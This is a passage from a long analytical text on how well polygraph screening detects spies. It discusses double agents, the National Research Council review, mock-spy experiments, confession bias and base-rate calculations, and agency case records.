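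A foreign source may also have less to fear than an employee. Montes faced prison if her test led to an investigation, while the Czech agent was only sent home. A Cuban official meeting the CIA on a business trip might lose only his American contact. If the test relies partly on fear of detection, such a source would be harder to catch than an employee with the same secret. The Korean agents were in the middle of a war and probably had much more to lose.

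The CIA did not always drop a source it had reason to distrust. Sullivan's Czech agent lost his access at once, but Fischer writes that the agency kept handling Soviet and Russian sources it knew were frauds. In 1995 the CIA admitted that over eight years it had issued 35 reports based on double agents and 60 based on suspected ones. A double agent's long career is therefore weak evidence that he passed a polygraph. He may have failed one and been kept on because his managers wanted to believe him or thought that even a controlled source was useful.

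### Why the sources give no failure rate either

Trabue's subject is the only Cuban double agent whose examiner has published an account of his passing the test. If he was the only one of the four dozen double agents to pass, about 2 per cent of them passed. If the CIA tested all four dozen and every one passed, as Carmichael's remark might suggest, the figure is 100 per cent. The published accounts do not narrow this range, because none gives the number tested.

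Even a full list of those tests would have the same gap as the employee cases, because it would omit any double agent whom the CIA turned away after a bad polygraph. Cuban intelligence would have known about both its failed and successful attempts, so Aspillaga could in principle have helped the CIA compare them. The agency has not published any such comparison.

Spies were common in these cases, unlike in the employee cases, so even a fairly accurate test would have left the CIA with mostly false sources. If 90 of 100 Cuban recruits were double agents, and the polygraph caught 80 per cent of them while wrongly failing 10 per cent of the honest recruits, 18 double agents and nine honest recruits would pass. Two-thirds of those who passed would be working for Cuba.

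The near-total failures in Cuba and East Germany could therefore have happened because the CIA tested few of its sources there, disregarded the results, or trusted passes that were wrong. Only the last would be a failure of the polygraph itself, and Trabue's case shows that it happened at least once.

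## The experiments on polygraph accuracy and the 2003 review

The cases of Montes and the Cuban whom Trabue tested prove that the polygraph can miss a spy, but researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from such cases. To calculate one, they need *ground truth* for everyone they count, meaning knowledge of who was lying that does not come from the test. They can get it by staging an offence and choosing who commits it, or by searching police files for suspects whose guilt or innocence later became clear.

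### Mock crimes

In a typical experiment, the researcher has some volunteers commit a pretend offence, such as stealing a document from an office, while the others do nothing wrong. An examiner who doesn't know which volunteers are guilty then tests them all. The researcher can count every error, including every guilty person who passes.

The volunteers are mostly university students, military trainees and people hired through employment agencies, and they have little to lose. The National Research Council found only one mock-crime study in which the result could affect the subjects outside the polygraph room, and that study was too small to be useful.

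Polygraph examiners argue that the low stakes in experiments make the test look less accurate than it is. A spy facing prison should fear the relevant questions more than a student in an experiment does, and so react more strongly. But an honest employee who fears a false accusation may also react strongly, which would produce more false positives. Researchers have not settled which effect is larger. Two earlier reviews linked stronger motivation to better accuracy, but one counted a $5 bonus as a strong incentive, and only one of its studies offered more than $20.

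The council thought it more likely that experiments overstate the test's accuracy, partly because this happens in medicine. New medical tests usually do worse in ordinary clinics than in early trials, where expert technicians apply them to clear-cut cases. A mock crime is also clear-cut, because the guilty volunteer has just done one thing and knows that the test is about it. Montes had been spying for more than nine years when the DIA tested her. Long habit may have weakened her reactions, but an experiment on volunteers who committed a mock crime the same day can't show whether it did.

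### How confessions hide false negatives

Field studies use real suspects, who have a lot to lose. Researchers usually take old charts from police or examiners' files and compare the results with what investigators later established. Often a confession established the suspect's guilt, and guilty suspects are more likely to confess if they have failed a polygraph, because the police press them harder and they may think they have been caught.

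The National Research Council used a made-up city to show how this distorts the results. The police test 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail and 100 pass. Of those who fail, 30 per cent confess, compared with 10 per cent of those who pass. Nobody proves the guilt of the suspects who don't confess.

| | Failed | Passed | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67% |
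| Guilty suspects who confessed | 60 | 10 | 86% |

A researcher who studies only the confirmed cases has only the data in the second row and reports a sensitivity of 86 per cent, although the true figure is 67 per cent. The police files contain 100 false negatives, but 90 of them look like unsolved cases, so the researcher leaves them out. If the true sensitivity were 80 per cent, the same method would give 92 per cent.

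If nobody who passed ever confessed, a study that used confessions to identify the guilty would report a sensitivity of 100 per cent, even for a test that missed most of them. Routine screening comes close to this, because examiners have little reason to press an employee who has passed, and a spy is unlikely to volunteer a confession.

Evidence other than a confession can also depend on the test, because a failed polygraph can lead detectives to concentrate on one suspect and find the evidence that convicts him. Examiners usually know something about the case before they begin, and their expectations may affect how they run the session. Having a second examiner rescore the charts without that information doesn't undo any effect the first examiner had on the suspect's reactions.

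### The accuracy index

Studies are hard to compare by their error rates alone. A strict examiner, who fails people on slightly suspicious charts, will catch more liars and accuse more honest people than a lenient one using the same instrument. The *accuracy index* is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so it doesn't depend on the pass mark. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

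Suppose an examiner scores six people from 0 to 10, with higher scores looking more deceptive. Three liars score 9, 7 and 4, and three truthful people score 6, 3 and 2. The liar has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairings of a liar with a truthful person. The exception is the liar who scored 4 and the truthful person who scored 6. The index is eight-ninths, or 0.89.

This does not mean that the test is right 89 per cent of the time, because the share of correct results depends on the score at which the examiner fails people. If the examiner fails everyone who scores 5 or more, one liar passes and one truthful person fails, so four of the six results (67 per cent) are correct. If the examiner fails only those who score 7 or more, five of the six (83 per cent) are correct. The National Research Council noted that, under a standard statistical model, a test that errs equally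 often on liars and truthful people is right 5 to 10 percentage points less often than its index might suggest. The share of correct results also depends on how many of the people tested are lying. Where spies are very rare, a test can be right about almost everyone and still miss most of the spies.

### How the review committee worked

The Energy Department paid for the review under a contract that the National Research Council disclosed at the front of the book. According to *National Academy of Sciences Polygraph Review*, a page on an anti-polygraph website, the project began in January 2001 with a budget of $860,000, and the report came out in October 2002.

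The committee's search found 194 separate studies. The National Research Council set six minimum standards. Researchers had to:

- describe the procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it;
- establish the truth independently;
- include both guilty and innocent people;
- report enough figures to calculate accuracy;
- have the charts scored by people who did not know the truth;
- in experiments, assign people properly to the guilty and innocent groups.

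Staff passed 102 studies to the committee, and two members rated each one. Only 57 studies met the minimum standards and had usable figures.

Most of those 57 studies were still of modest quality. On a five-point scale, ten received a good rating for the soundness of their design and five for their relevance to real testing. The committee thought few would have won funding from the main American science agencies. It did not combine the studies into a single estimate, because they differed too much from one another and most had little bearing on security screening. It concentrated on the middle half of the results, which ran from 0.81 to 0.91.

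| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of data | 52 | 7 |
| Polygraph examinations | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median accuracy index | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Students with nothing to lose and criminal suspects gave similar results, but the National Research Council pointed out that none of the seven field studies established the truth about suspects fully independently of the polygraph. The field figure is therefore too high by an unknown amount, and the similarity offers little reassurance. One of the seven, a doctoral dissertation by the president of a polygraph company, had an index of almost exactly 1. It examined 122 tests that used the author's own technique and reported seven inconclusive results and no errors.

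The laboratory results also varied widely. Among experiments in which about one truthful person in ten failed, the share of guilty people caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. The National Research Council checked whether test type, sample size, study quality or funding source explained the spread, and found that none did. An agency therefore has no good way to tell which of these experiments its own testing most resembles.

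### What the committee concluded

The National Research Council committee concluded that, in people with no training in countermeasures, specific-incident tests distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought that chance and poor study design were very unlikely to explain so many positive results, but it called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

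One reason was the lack of a good theory. No bodily reaction occurs only in liars, and people can consciously control some of the processes that affect the readings. The committee found no serious attempt to establish that polygraph scores measure what the theory says they measure. Researchers who don't know why a lying student reacts can't predict whether a trained spy will react the same way.

The test also shows no sign of having become more accurate over time. The National Research Council calculated a median accuracy index of 0.94 for results reported before 1980, 0.86 for the 1980s and 0.85 for later ones. The early figure comes from only eight datasets, so the apparent decline may not be real.

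It is also unclear whether some people are naturally harder to catch. A spy who acts from conviction, as Montes did, may feel no guilt about lying to an examiner. The nearest evidence comes from mock-crime experiments that compared psychopaths with other people. The National Research Council cited three, two of them in prisons, and psychopaths were no harder to detect in any of them. These results count against the idea that a person must feel guilt to fail. But the committee thought the research on personality was too thin to settle the matter, and studies of psychopaths are weak evidence about spies who act from political conviction.

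The committee believed the published figures were too high, even for specific-incident tests. It could not say by how much, but it would not count on the polygraph reaching an accuracy index of 0.90 or better in practice, and many members would have set the limit considerably lower. It expected accuracy in screening to be lower still, because the questions are vaguer and the truth of an answer is harder to establish.

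The committee found only one study of real screening that compared the results with the truth. It covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. Examiners asked about past convictions, bankruptcy and recent marijuana use. The researchers checked the answers against public records and urine tests, but in some cases they relied on confessions. The accuracy index was 0.81. The committee left the study out of its 57 studies because the examiners had scored the charts by impression, in a way nobody else could repeat.

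Even if the Atlanta figure is right, it is weak evidence of how well polygraph screening detects spies. More than three-quarters of the applicants lied about at least one item, and the questions concerned definite facts, such as whether a court in Georgia had convicted them of a felony. The committee guessed that other kinds of security screening would be less accurate. Unlike a recruited spy, an applicant hiding a bankruptcy also has no foreign intelligence service helping him.

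When it reviewed polygraph tests of job applicants, the National Research Council found no plausible theory, and no evidence, linking past conduct such as drug use to a future decision to leak secrets.

The committee also warned that countermeasures could undermine any value that screening has if they work for people who pose major security threats. It found no published research on the use of countermeasures by highly motivated and extensively trained people, and it received no classified research on the subject when it asked federal agencies for it.

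The National Research Council committee also worried that agencies that depend on the polygraph had paid for much of the research. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute both trained examiners and sponsored studies of their accuracy. The committee had heard reports of agencies suppressing findings and removing researchers, mostly from the early 1990s, but it did not investigate them. Two agencies did not give it unclassified reports it had requested. The committee found that studies funded by polygraph agencies did not report higher accuracy than the rest, but it could compare only the studies it was able to see.

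### Experiments with mock spies

In a few experiments closer to espionage screening, volunteers played spies and examiners asked about espionage and sabotage. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute ran most of them. In 1989 Gordon Barland, Charles Honts and Steven Barger reported three of the institute's experiments. In the first, examiners from four government agencies each used their own agency's format. They cleared 97.2 per cent of the innocent volunteers but caught only 33.7 per cent of the guilty, according to the institute's *A Comparison of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates* (1995).

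The results for the counterintelligence-scope test depended on the type of comparison question. Examiners who steered people into denying minor wrongdoing caught 8 per cent of the mock spies, while those who openly told people to lie on these questions caught 48 per cent.

The institute later argued that these figures were too low. If a guilty volunteer failed but did not confess, the examiner tested that person again, and a pass on the second test replaced the failure. A volunteer who knew the examiner suspected him may have had less reason to react the second time. The examiners also asked about spying "against the United States", which the volunteers had not really done.

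These criticisms are fair if the aim is to measure how well the charts reveal lies. But the researchers counted the second test because agencies count it too. The low figure may therefore be a better guide to the outcome of a whole session, which decides whether a spy keeps his access, than to what the first chart shows.

*The Detection of Deception for Multiple Issues* (Barland, Honts and Barger, 1990) describes what appears to be the second of the three experiments. The subjects were 100 army trainees with an average age of 20. Some were innocent, and the others committed one, two or three mock crimes: stealing a classified document, photographing classified equipment and smashing classified equipment. Half took a single test on all three crimes, and the other half took a separate test on each. The examiners, all instructors at the institute, did not question anyone after the test.

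Examiners caught 26 of 39 guilty trainees with the single test and 31 of 38 with the separate tests. Only five guilty trainees passed, and the results for the rest were inconclusive. The detection rate was far higher than in the first experiment, but the examiners cleared fewer than half of the innocent trainees. More than three-quarters of the trainees were guilty, and the questions named specific acts, so the experiment was closer to a criminal investigation than to screening.

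The examiners could not tell which crimes a guilty trainee had committed. They judged guilty trainees deceptive on 36 per cent of the crimes the trainees had committed and on the same share of those they had not. Barland and his co-authors therefore warned that choosing the questions with the strongest reactions for further testing could mislead examiners.

This is a serious problem for screening, because the examiner asks the person to explain the topic that drew a reaction. A spy might react most strongly to a question about leaks, admit to taking a document home, and satisfy the examiner. The National Research Council thought that an examiner who followed up this way might do no better than one who chose the topic by flipping a coin. A spy could therefore react to the test and still pass without trying to influence the charts.

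A 1981 Army experiment had one better result. *Validation and Screening Study of CI Screening Test* (Barland, 2012) reports that one scoring method could identify the exact question on which a person was lying, though other methods tried in the experiment could not.

### The Test for Espionage and Sabotage

Partly in response to these weak results, the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute designed the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which the Energy Department later used. It asks about two topics at a time instead of four, and the examiner follows a more standard script. In 1995 the institute compared the new test with two versions of the older counterintelligence-scope test.

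An employment agency recruited people living near Fort McClellan, Alabama, and each person received $30 for taking part. The researchers analysed results from 277 of them, including 90 who played a spy. Some of the spies stole a classified document and passed it to an accomplice. Others destroyed a document or computer disk, or met a supposed German agent in a parked car and heard what he wanted. Each mock spy received $100 for the crime and had to return it afterwards. The researchers did not believe they could make the volunteers feel fear or guilt, so the staff who ran the scenes plotted with them to "beat" the examiners.

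The new test caught 25 of 30 mock spies, and the two older versions caught 15 of 29 and 17 of 31. The new test's result was the best for any of the institute's screening formats up to that point. But with only 30 mock spies, its true detection rate, allowing for chance, could be anywhere from about two-thirds to more than nine in ten.

| Experiment | Mock spies caught | Innocent people cleared |
|---|---|---|
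| 1989, four agencies' formats | 34% | 97% |
| 1990, one test on three crimes | 67% | 55% |
| 1990, a separate test on each crime | 82% | 42% |
| 1995, older test, steered denials | 52% | 94% |
| 1995, older test, instructed lies | 55% | 89% |
| 1995, Test for Espionage and Sabotage | 83% | 86% |

In the percentages for 1990 and 1995, an inconclusive result counts as neither a catch nor a clearance. The formats that caught more mock spies generally cleared fewer innocent people. The new test did well on both counts, but the National Research Council found a bias in its favour. When an innocent volunteer failed, the examiner looked for an innocent explanation, and the researchers could then drop that person from the results. They dropped eight people this way. With those eight put back and inconclusive results left out, the share of innocent people the new test cleared falls from 89 to 81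 per cent.

The mock spies also behaved very unlike real ones. The researchers told them to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them. Eight confessed before the test began, so the researchers left them out. A real examiner has to ask about a whole career, but the questions here covered only acts committed "during this project", so everyone knew exactly what the examiner was looking for.

The institute issued a second report on the new test, *Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates*, in August 1995. Reed wrote in *Test of Espionage and Sabotage (TES) Expansion and Validation Study* that examiners in both earlier studies had identified guilty and innocent people at rates significantly better than chance. But both studies had used the phrase "during this project", and one aim of her study was to find out how much the phrase had helped.

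Only one of the institute's three studies of the test met the review committee's standards, an undated study by Reed that is probably this one. The National Research Council took an accuracy index of 0.90 from it, with about 85 per cent of guilty people caught and 78 per cent of innocent people cleared. All three studies shared the bias in how they treated innocent people who failed. The committee also accepted two small pilot studies of job-applicant tests, whose results were in the bottom quarter of all those it reviewed.

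None of these mock spies resembled a pre-recruited agent. They had agreed to help with research, had no foreign intelligence service supporting them and had kept their secret only briefly. At most, the experiments show how well the test works on cooperative beginners. Even among these, it missed between about one in six and more than nine in ten, depending on the format.

### The dispute since the review

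Supporters of comparison question tests now say that research puts their accuracy at 90 per cent or higher and that the 2003 review supports this. They also argue that courts should accept the results as scientific evidence. About fifteen years after the review, critics surveyed the newer research and replied that the quality of the research had hardly changed, that the error rate was still unknown and that the supporters had misrepresented the review's findings.

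The critics are right about what the committee found. The National Research Council warned that its accuracy index was not a percentage of correct results, and said the test could not be relied on to reach even 0.90. By the council's rule of thumb, the median index of 0.89 in field studies means that about 79 to 84 per cent of results are correct when the test is equally likely to err on liars and truthful people. This range does not account for the biases in the field studies.

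Supporters could still be right that the test has improved or that later research is better, but to show this they would need studies in which researchers established the truth independently of the polygraph and the subjects had something to lose. Much of the dispute is about criminal cases, where an examiner asks a suspect about a known event. Even strong evidence that the test works in those cases would not show how well it works on an applicant who has been working for a foreign service for a year.

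### Experiments that nobody had run

The National Research Council suggested several kinds of field research that it had not found in the public literature. In one, an agency would train actors to deceive and send them to its examiners as applicants for sensitive jobs. The examiners would not know which applicants were actors, and the researchers would know the truth about each actor in advance. Of the designs the committee discussed, this comes closest to testing a spy recruited before being hired. The actors would still have less at stake than a spy, because they would risk only failing the test.

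Another suggestion avoids that problem by using real spies. Examiners would score a mix of charts from confessed foreign agents and randomly chosen people in the same screening programme, without knowing which were which. The committee wanted only agents whom investigators had uncovered without the polygraph. Montes's 1994 examination would have qualified, but the DIA has probably lost or destroyed the charts.

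## What a pass is worth when spies are rare

Almost everyone who passes a screening polygraph is honest, but this would be true even if the test were useless, because almost everyone who takes it is honest. To show what the test contributes, the National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it expected the polygraph to reach in practice.

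The results depend on the threshold, the score at which the examiner fails someone. The council calls a strict threshold "suspicious" and a lenient one "friendly".

| | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 340 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,650 | 9,951 |

At the strict threshold, 1,606 people fail and only eight are spies, or about one in 200. There is no more accurate test to follow a failed polygraph, as a biopsy can follow a worrying mammogram, so investigators would have to look into all 1,606 people by ordinary means. The lenient threshold leaves them only 41 people to investigate, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs.

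The lenient version correctly classifies 99.5 per cent of the workforce, less than the 99.9 per cent an agency would get right by testing nobody and declaring everyone loyal.

These figures come from a simple statistical model in which the scores of spies and honest people follow overlapping bell curves of the same width. The National Research Council warned against taking the exact numbers literally, but thought any credible alternative model would give results of the same order of magnitude.

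### Why moving the threshold only swaps one error for another

Some nervous honest employees score worse than some calm spies, so any threshold will fail some honest employees, pass some spies, or both. A stricter threshold catches more spies but also fails more honest employees.

As the threshold gets stricter, the test also fails more loyal employees for each extra spy it catches. Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one catches three more spies and fails 301 more loyal employees, about 100 for each extra spy. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches another three spies but fails another 1,258 loyal employees, about 420 for each extra spy. Only a test that better separates spies from loyal employees can reduce both kinds of error at once.

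The National Research Council found little awareness of this trade-off among the agencies it met. It also suspected that examiners shift the threshold without changing the official pass mark, for instance by being more or less friendly during a session. Even people reading the same charts can differ widely. In a 1981 study by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, which the council describes, six interpreters read 30 charts from a mock crime and rated on an eight-point scale how confident they were that each person was guilty. With the same cut-off for all six, the share of innocent people who failed would have ranged from 27 to 76 per cent, depending on the interpreter.

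Agencies seem to have chosen lenient thresholds. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report in which 290 of 8,784 people, about 3 per cent, showed a significant response or disclosed something substantive. The FBI's director said that fewer than 1 per cent of about 700 staff tested in 2001 and 2002 still had unresolved results. Since nearly all these people were presumably innocent, the share who failed is close to the false-positive rate. From that rate, the council could calculate what share of spies such a programme would catch at different levels of accuracy.

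| Assumed accuracy index | Spies caught if 3% of staff fail | Spies caught if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 14% | 7% |

The Defense Department's 3 per cent includes people who admitted something without a bad chart. Fewer than 3 per cent may therefore have failed on their charts alone, which would make the true sensitivity lower than the middle column suggests.

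### The chance that someone who passed is a spy

Three numbers determine how much a pass should reassure an agency: the base rate of spies (*p*), the share of spies who fail, called the sensitivity (*s*), and the share of loyal people who fail (*f*).

A spy who passes has to be a spy, which has probability *p*, and then has to escape the test, which has probability 1 − *s*. Spies who pass therefore make up *p*(1 − *s*) of everyone tested. By the same reasoning, loyal people who pass make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The chance that someone who passed is a spy is the first group divided by both groups together:

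*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

In the invented workforce, *p* is 0.001. At the strict threshold, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so spies who pass make up 0.0002 of the workforce and loyal people who pass make up about 0.839. The chance that someone who passes is a spy is therefore 0.02 per cent, or about one in 4,200. At the lenient threshold, where *s* is 0.2 and *f* is about 0.004, it is 0.08 per cent, or about one in 1,250. Before the test, it was 0.10 per cent, or one in 1,000.

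A security officer who assumed that an untested employee was loyal would be right 99.90 per cent of the time. That rises to 99.92 per cent if the employee passes a lenient test and 99.98 per cent if they pass a strict one, so nearly all of the reassurance comes from the rarity of spies.

A pass at the strict threshold cuts the risk that someone is a spy by about three-quarters, because only 20 per cent of spies pass, compared with 84 per cent of loyal people. This would matter a good deal if spies were common. In the council's parallel example of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, a pass at the same threshold lowers the chance that a suspect is guilty from 50 per cent to 19 per cent. A pass at a lenient threshold lowers the risk much less, however common the guilty are, because most of them pass too.

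Even the strict threshold performs worse with a less accurate test. According to the National Research Council, to catch eight of the ten spies an agency would have to fail 3,616 loyal employees if the test had an accuracy index of 0.80, and 5,072 if the index were 0.70. By the formula above, the chance that someone who passed is a spy would be about 0.03 per cent and 0.04 per cent respectively. No one knows which index applies to real screening, and the National Research Council found that the federal agencies using the test did not collect data in a form that would let anyone find out.

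The base rate matters more than the accuracy, and nobody has measured either. The National Research Council calculated how many loyal people would fail for each spy caught when the test catches 80 per cent of spies. With one spy in 1,000, lowering the accuracy index from 0.90 to 0.60 raises the number from 208 to 741. With the index still at 0.90, raising the base rate to one in ten lowers the number from 208 to about two.

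One in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the true rate may be far lower. The National Research Council counted one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, though this leaves out any who were never caught. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the strict threshold would fail about 2,000 loyal employees for every spy it caught. Before the test, a given employee would have a 0.01 per cent chance of being a spy, which is already lower than the chance after a strict pass in the original example.

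After talking with polygraph and counterintelligence staff at several agencies, including the FBI, the council believed that many of them nevertheless considered anyone who passed "cleared" of suspicion. Agencies do not normally investigate such people further. If a pass also leads an agency to relax its other precautions, a spy who passes may be safer than if the agency had never tested anyone.

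### When the spy has prepared

The formula uses a single sensitivity for all spies, but spies trained by a foreign service may be harder to catch than the people in the accuracy studies.

Suppose prepared agents have only a 30 per cent chance of failing at the strict threshold. This figure is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement for trained foreign agents. The false-positive rate stays at 16 per cent, because the agents' preparation doesn't affect honest employees. If all ten spies are prepared, seven pass on average, and the chance that someone who passed is a spy is again about 0.08 per cent. The agency has failed nearly 1,600 loyal employees, and a pass is only about as reassuring as one at the lenient threshold.

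If preparation lowered the agents' chance of failing to 16 per cent, they would pass as often as honest people do, and a pass would carry no information. If it lowered the chance further, a pass would very slightly raise the probability that a person was a spy.

A real workforce might contain both prepared and unprepared spies. If five of the ten are prepared, and the test catches the assumed 30 per cent of them and 80 per cent of the rest, then on average 3.5 prepared spies and one unprepared spy will pass. Because the test catches mainly unprepared spies, the prepared share rises from half of the spies before the test to almost four-fifths of those who remain after it.

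The true share of prepared agents who fail the polygraph could be well above 30 per cent. Some examiners look for signs of countermeasures, and the National Research Council did not know whether a deceptive person could fool an examiner trained to spot them. If Sullivan's account of the Czech double agent is right, at least one trained agent failed. The share cannot be worked out from case reports of agents who passed, because they rarely show what preparation the agents had.

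### Passing again and again

Agencies retest their staff, so a spy with a long career may have to pass several tests. If a spy has an 80 per cent chance of failing each test, and the result of one test doesn't affect the next, the chance of passing five in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent (roughly one spy in 3,000).

But a sensitivity of 80 per cent could also mean that four spies in five fail every time and the fifth always passes, perhaps because of temperament or training. One round of testing would give the same results either way, but a spy's chance of passing five tests would be 20 per cent, the same as the chance of passing one.

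The truth probably lies in between. If one spy in ten always passes and the other nine each have an 89 per cent chance of failing, the sensitivity in any single round is still 80 per cent, and about 10 per cent of spies pass all five tests. After the first few rounds, almost every spy left is one who always passes, so further testing catches very few more. The National Research Council describes the same limit on combining different tests. The chances of a miss multiply only if the tests are independent, and any dependence reduces the gain.

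Experiments could show how often a polygraph test repeats an error on the same person, but few researchers have tested anyone twice on the same matter. One such experiment appears in a journal issue from the American Polygraph Association (2000). William Yankee and Douglas Grimsley had 36 students take a digital watch from a locked desk drawer, while another 36 did nothing wrong. The same examiner tested each student on two consecutive days.

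On the first day 20 of the guilty students failed, three passed and 13 had inconclusive results. On the second day 16 failed, five passed and 15 were inconclusive. These totals cannot distinguish between the two readings of sensitivity, because anywhere from none to all three of the students who passed on the first day could have passed again on the second. An agency would need to know that overlap for spies tested years apart, who are very different from students tested a day apart.

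Yankee and Grimsley also had the examiner tell a third of the people the correct result of their first test, tell a third the wrong result, and tell the rest nothing. What they were told made no significant difference to accuracy on the second test. This is mildly reassuring for agencies, since a spy who has passed once might grow more confident. But each group had only 24 people, about half of them guilty, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

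Frequent testing at a strict threshold would also wrongly flag many honest staff. If each test fails 16 per cent of them and the errors are independent, 58 per cent will fail at least once in five tests. An agency could not investigate more than half of its workforce, so it would have a strong reason to choose a lenient threshold, under which each test catches few spies.

The National Research Council considered this situation by imagining that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, had taken three polygraph tests during that time under the lenient protocol the bureau later used. The council judged that he would most likely never have failed unless the accuracy index was as high as 0.90. Its sensitivities for a programme that fails 1 per cent of people support this judgement. If the three results are independent, his chance of failing at least once is 66 per cent with an index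 of 0.90, 34 per cent with 0.80 and 20 per cent with 0.70. Countermeasures, or a natural tendency to pass, would reduce all three figures. Even if he had failed, most of the colleagues who also failed would have been innocent.

### Sending more than one agent

A foreign service can send several agents. If it sends three and each has an 80 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, so there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one gets through. With ten agents, the chance that at least one gets through rises to 89 per cent. With three agents who each have only the assumed 30 per cent chance of failing, it is 97 per cent.

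These figures again hold only if the results are independent, but agents from the same service may have had the same training. If the training works for all three or for none, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 49 per cent to 20 per cent, but the chance that all three get through rises from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent.

How many agents a foreign service would risk depends on what it loses when one fails. It may lose very little when an applicant is rejected, but an employee who fails and confesses could expose a handler or other agents. Outsiders don't know how many agents foreign services have sent, or how often those agents prepared together. Velazquez and Montes allegedly asked together for practice polygraphs. If the Cubans agreed, the two women's results would not have been independent.

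## Agency records: spies caught, admissions gained and spies kept away

Officials at agencies that screen with the polygraph defend it by citing spies it has exposed, admissions that no other check produced, and spies who avoided jobs that required it. They rarely cite an error rate. Some of the people in these records were already tied to a foreign service when they applied, so the agencies' evidence bears directly on agents like Montes.

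### Spies the test caught

On 10 October 2002, at the press conference on the National Academies review, committee member Kathryn Laskey said that polygraph testing had never caught a spy. Several national newspapers quoted her the next day. John Sullivan, the former CIA examiner, objected in his letter to the Federation of American Scientists. By his account, Laskey told him that she had wanted to take the words back as soon as she said them. She also said she supposed she would have to write a letter, but he was still waiting for it when he wrote his own. Paul Stern, who ran the study, told Sullivan that he didn't know whether her statement was true and that the study had not addressed the question.

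This is only Sullivan's side of the conversations, but a single counter-example is enough to make Laskey's statement false, and Sullivan gives several. The clearest is Sharon Scranage, a CIA employee who took a routine retest in 1985. After five days of testing and interrogation, she confessed to spying for Ghana and went to prison. Sullivan also describes a woman who admitted in a 1977 retest that she had passed classified information to a member of a foreign intelligence service. The CIA let her retire, over the FBI's protests, and has never named her. She was the first CIA employee to admit espionage during a polygraph test, almost thirty years after the agency adopted the polygraph. It may have taken that long partly because the CIA seldom retested its staff before the mid-1970s.

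Sullivan's other named example is Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia after years at the agency. His charts in a 1995 test were doubtful, and the FBI arrested him about a year later, in November 1996. It is unclear whether the charts started the inquiry or added to existing suspicions. Saying the polygraph caught him therefore probably gives the test too much credit, though it may have supplied a valuable lead.

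Scranage and Nicholson both began spying after the CIA had hired them. Sullivan mentions one case in his letter that is closer to recruitment before hiring, in which a colleague caught a Soviet-bloc agent who had applied to work for the CIA. He gives no name or date there and refers readers to his memoir for the details.

In a more recent case, Chinese intelligence recruited Glenn Duffie Shriver before he applied to the CIA, and he pleaded guilty in 2010 without ever getting the job. His case shows that vetting can stop such an agent, but it is unclear what the polygraph contributed. If the CIA already suspected him, his test was not routine screening.

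The largest collection of such cases is the *SECOM Report on Polygraph* (1984) by the DCI Security Committee, an interagency body under the Director of Central Intelligence. It summarises 49 cases, mostly from 1980 to 1983, and classes 22 of them as espionage. In five of the 22, the person was already a suspect or in custody, so the test was closer to a specific-incident test than to screening. One of the five worked with four other people in a communications centre that was leaking secrets to a foreign service.

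Another five were applicants who seem to have been involved with a foreign service when they applied:

- A would-be translator admitted that a Soviet-bloc service had given him a secret way to receive instructions in the United States, and that he had been in contact with it that way after he arrived.
- Another translator made increasingly damaging admissions about recent work for members of a foreign intelligence service.
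- An applicant for an investigative post confessed to gathering intelligence for a Far Eastern service.
- An applicant for a clerical job showed deception about current work for a foreign service and about whether it had told him to seek a government job.
- A serviceman with access to code secrets reacted to the relevant questions in two sessions several weeks apart. He admitted only petty crimes, but his access was withdrawn, and during the investigation he was found dead in his car. It later emerged that he had been spying for the Soviet Union.

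In the first four cases, a background investigation had found nothing wrong. If the summaries are accurate, the polygraph has stopped several pre-recruited agents whom other checks missed. Catching them as applicants is especially valuable because they have usually not yet seen the agency's secrets. Sullivan estimates in his letter that Aldrich Ames did more than 90 per cent of his damage between his first test, taken before he began spying, and his second.

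The paper has serious limits as evidence. The DCI Security Committee acknowledged the main one when it wrote that its survey made no "pretense of objectivity". A bill to restrict the test was pending, and the committee wanted to show Congress that the test was useful. The committee chose the cases, hid which agency each came from and gave no names, so outsiders can't check them. It also didn't report how many people the agencies had tested, or how many spies had passed.

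The five cases also vary in strength. The account of the clerical applicant includes no confession to spying. He had left a job at a foreign embassy off his form, which is suspicious, but honest people fail polygraphs too. The dead serviceman's case is the strongest, because investigators later had grounds other than the polygraph chart to conclude that he was a spy.

### What people admitted

The Joint Security Commission, which reviewed security for the Defense Secretary and the Director of Central Intelligence, concluded in 1994 that the polygraph's most important product was more likely to be an admission than a chart reading. A 1994 journal issue from the American Polygraph Association reprints the commission's findings and the Defense Department's polygraph report for fiscal 1993. The department's report for fiscal 1999 gives comparable figures.

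| Counterintelligence-scope tests | Fiscal 1993 | Fiscal 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 17,970 | 8,289 |
| Made a relevant admission | 748 (4.2%) | 197 (2.4%) |
| Admitted something, then satisfied the examiner | 729 | 189 |
| Admitted something, still judged deceptive | 17 | 7 |
| Judged deceptive, admitted nothing | 23 | 1 |

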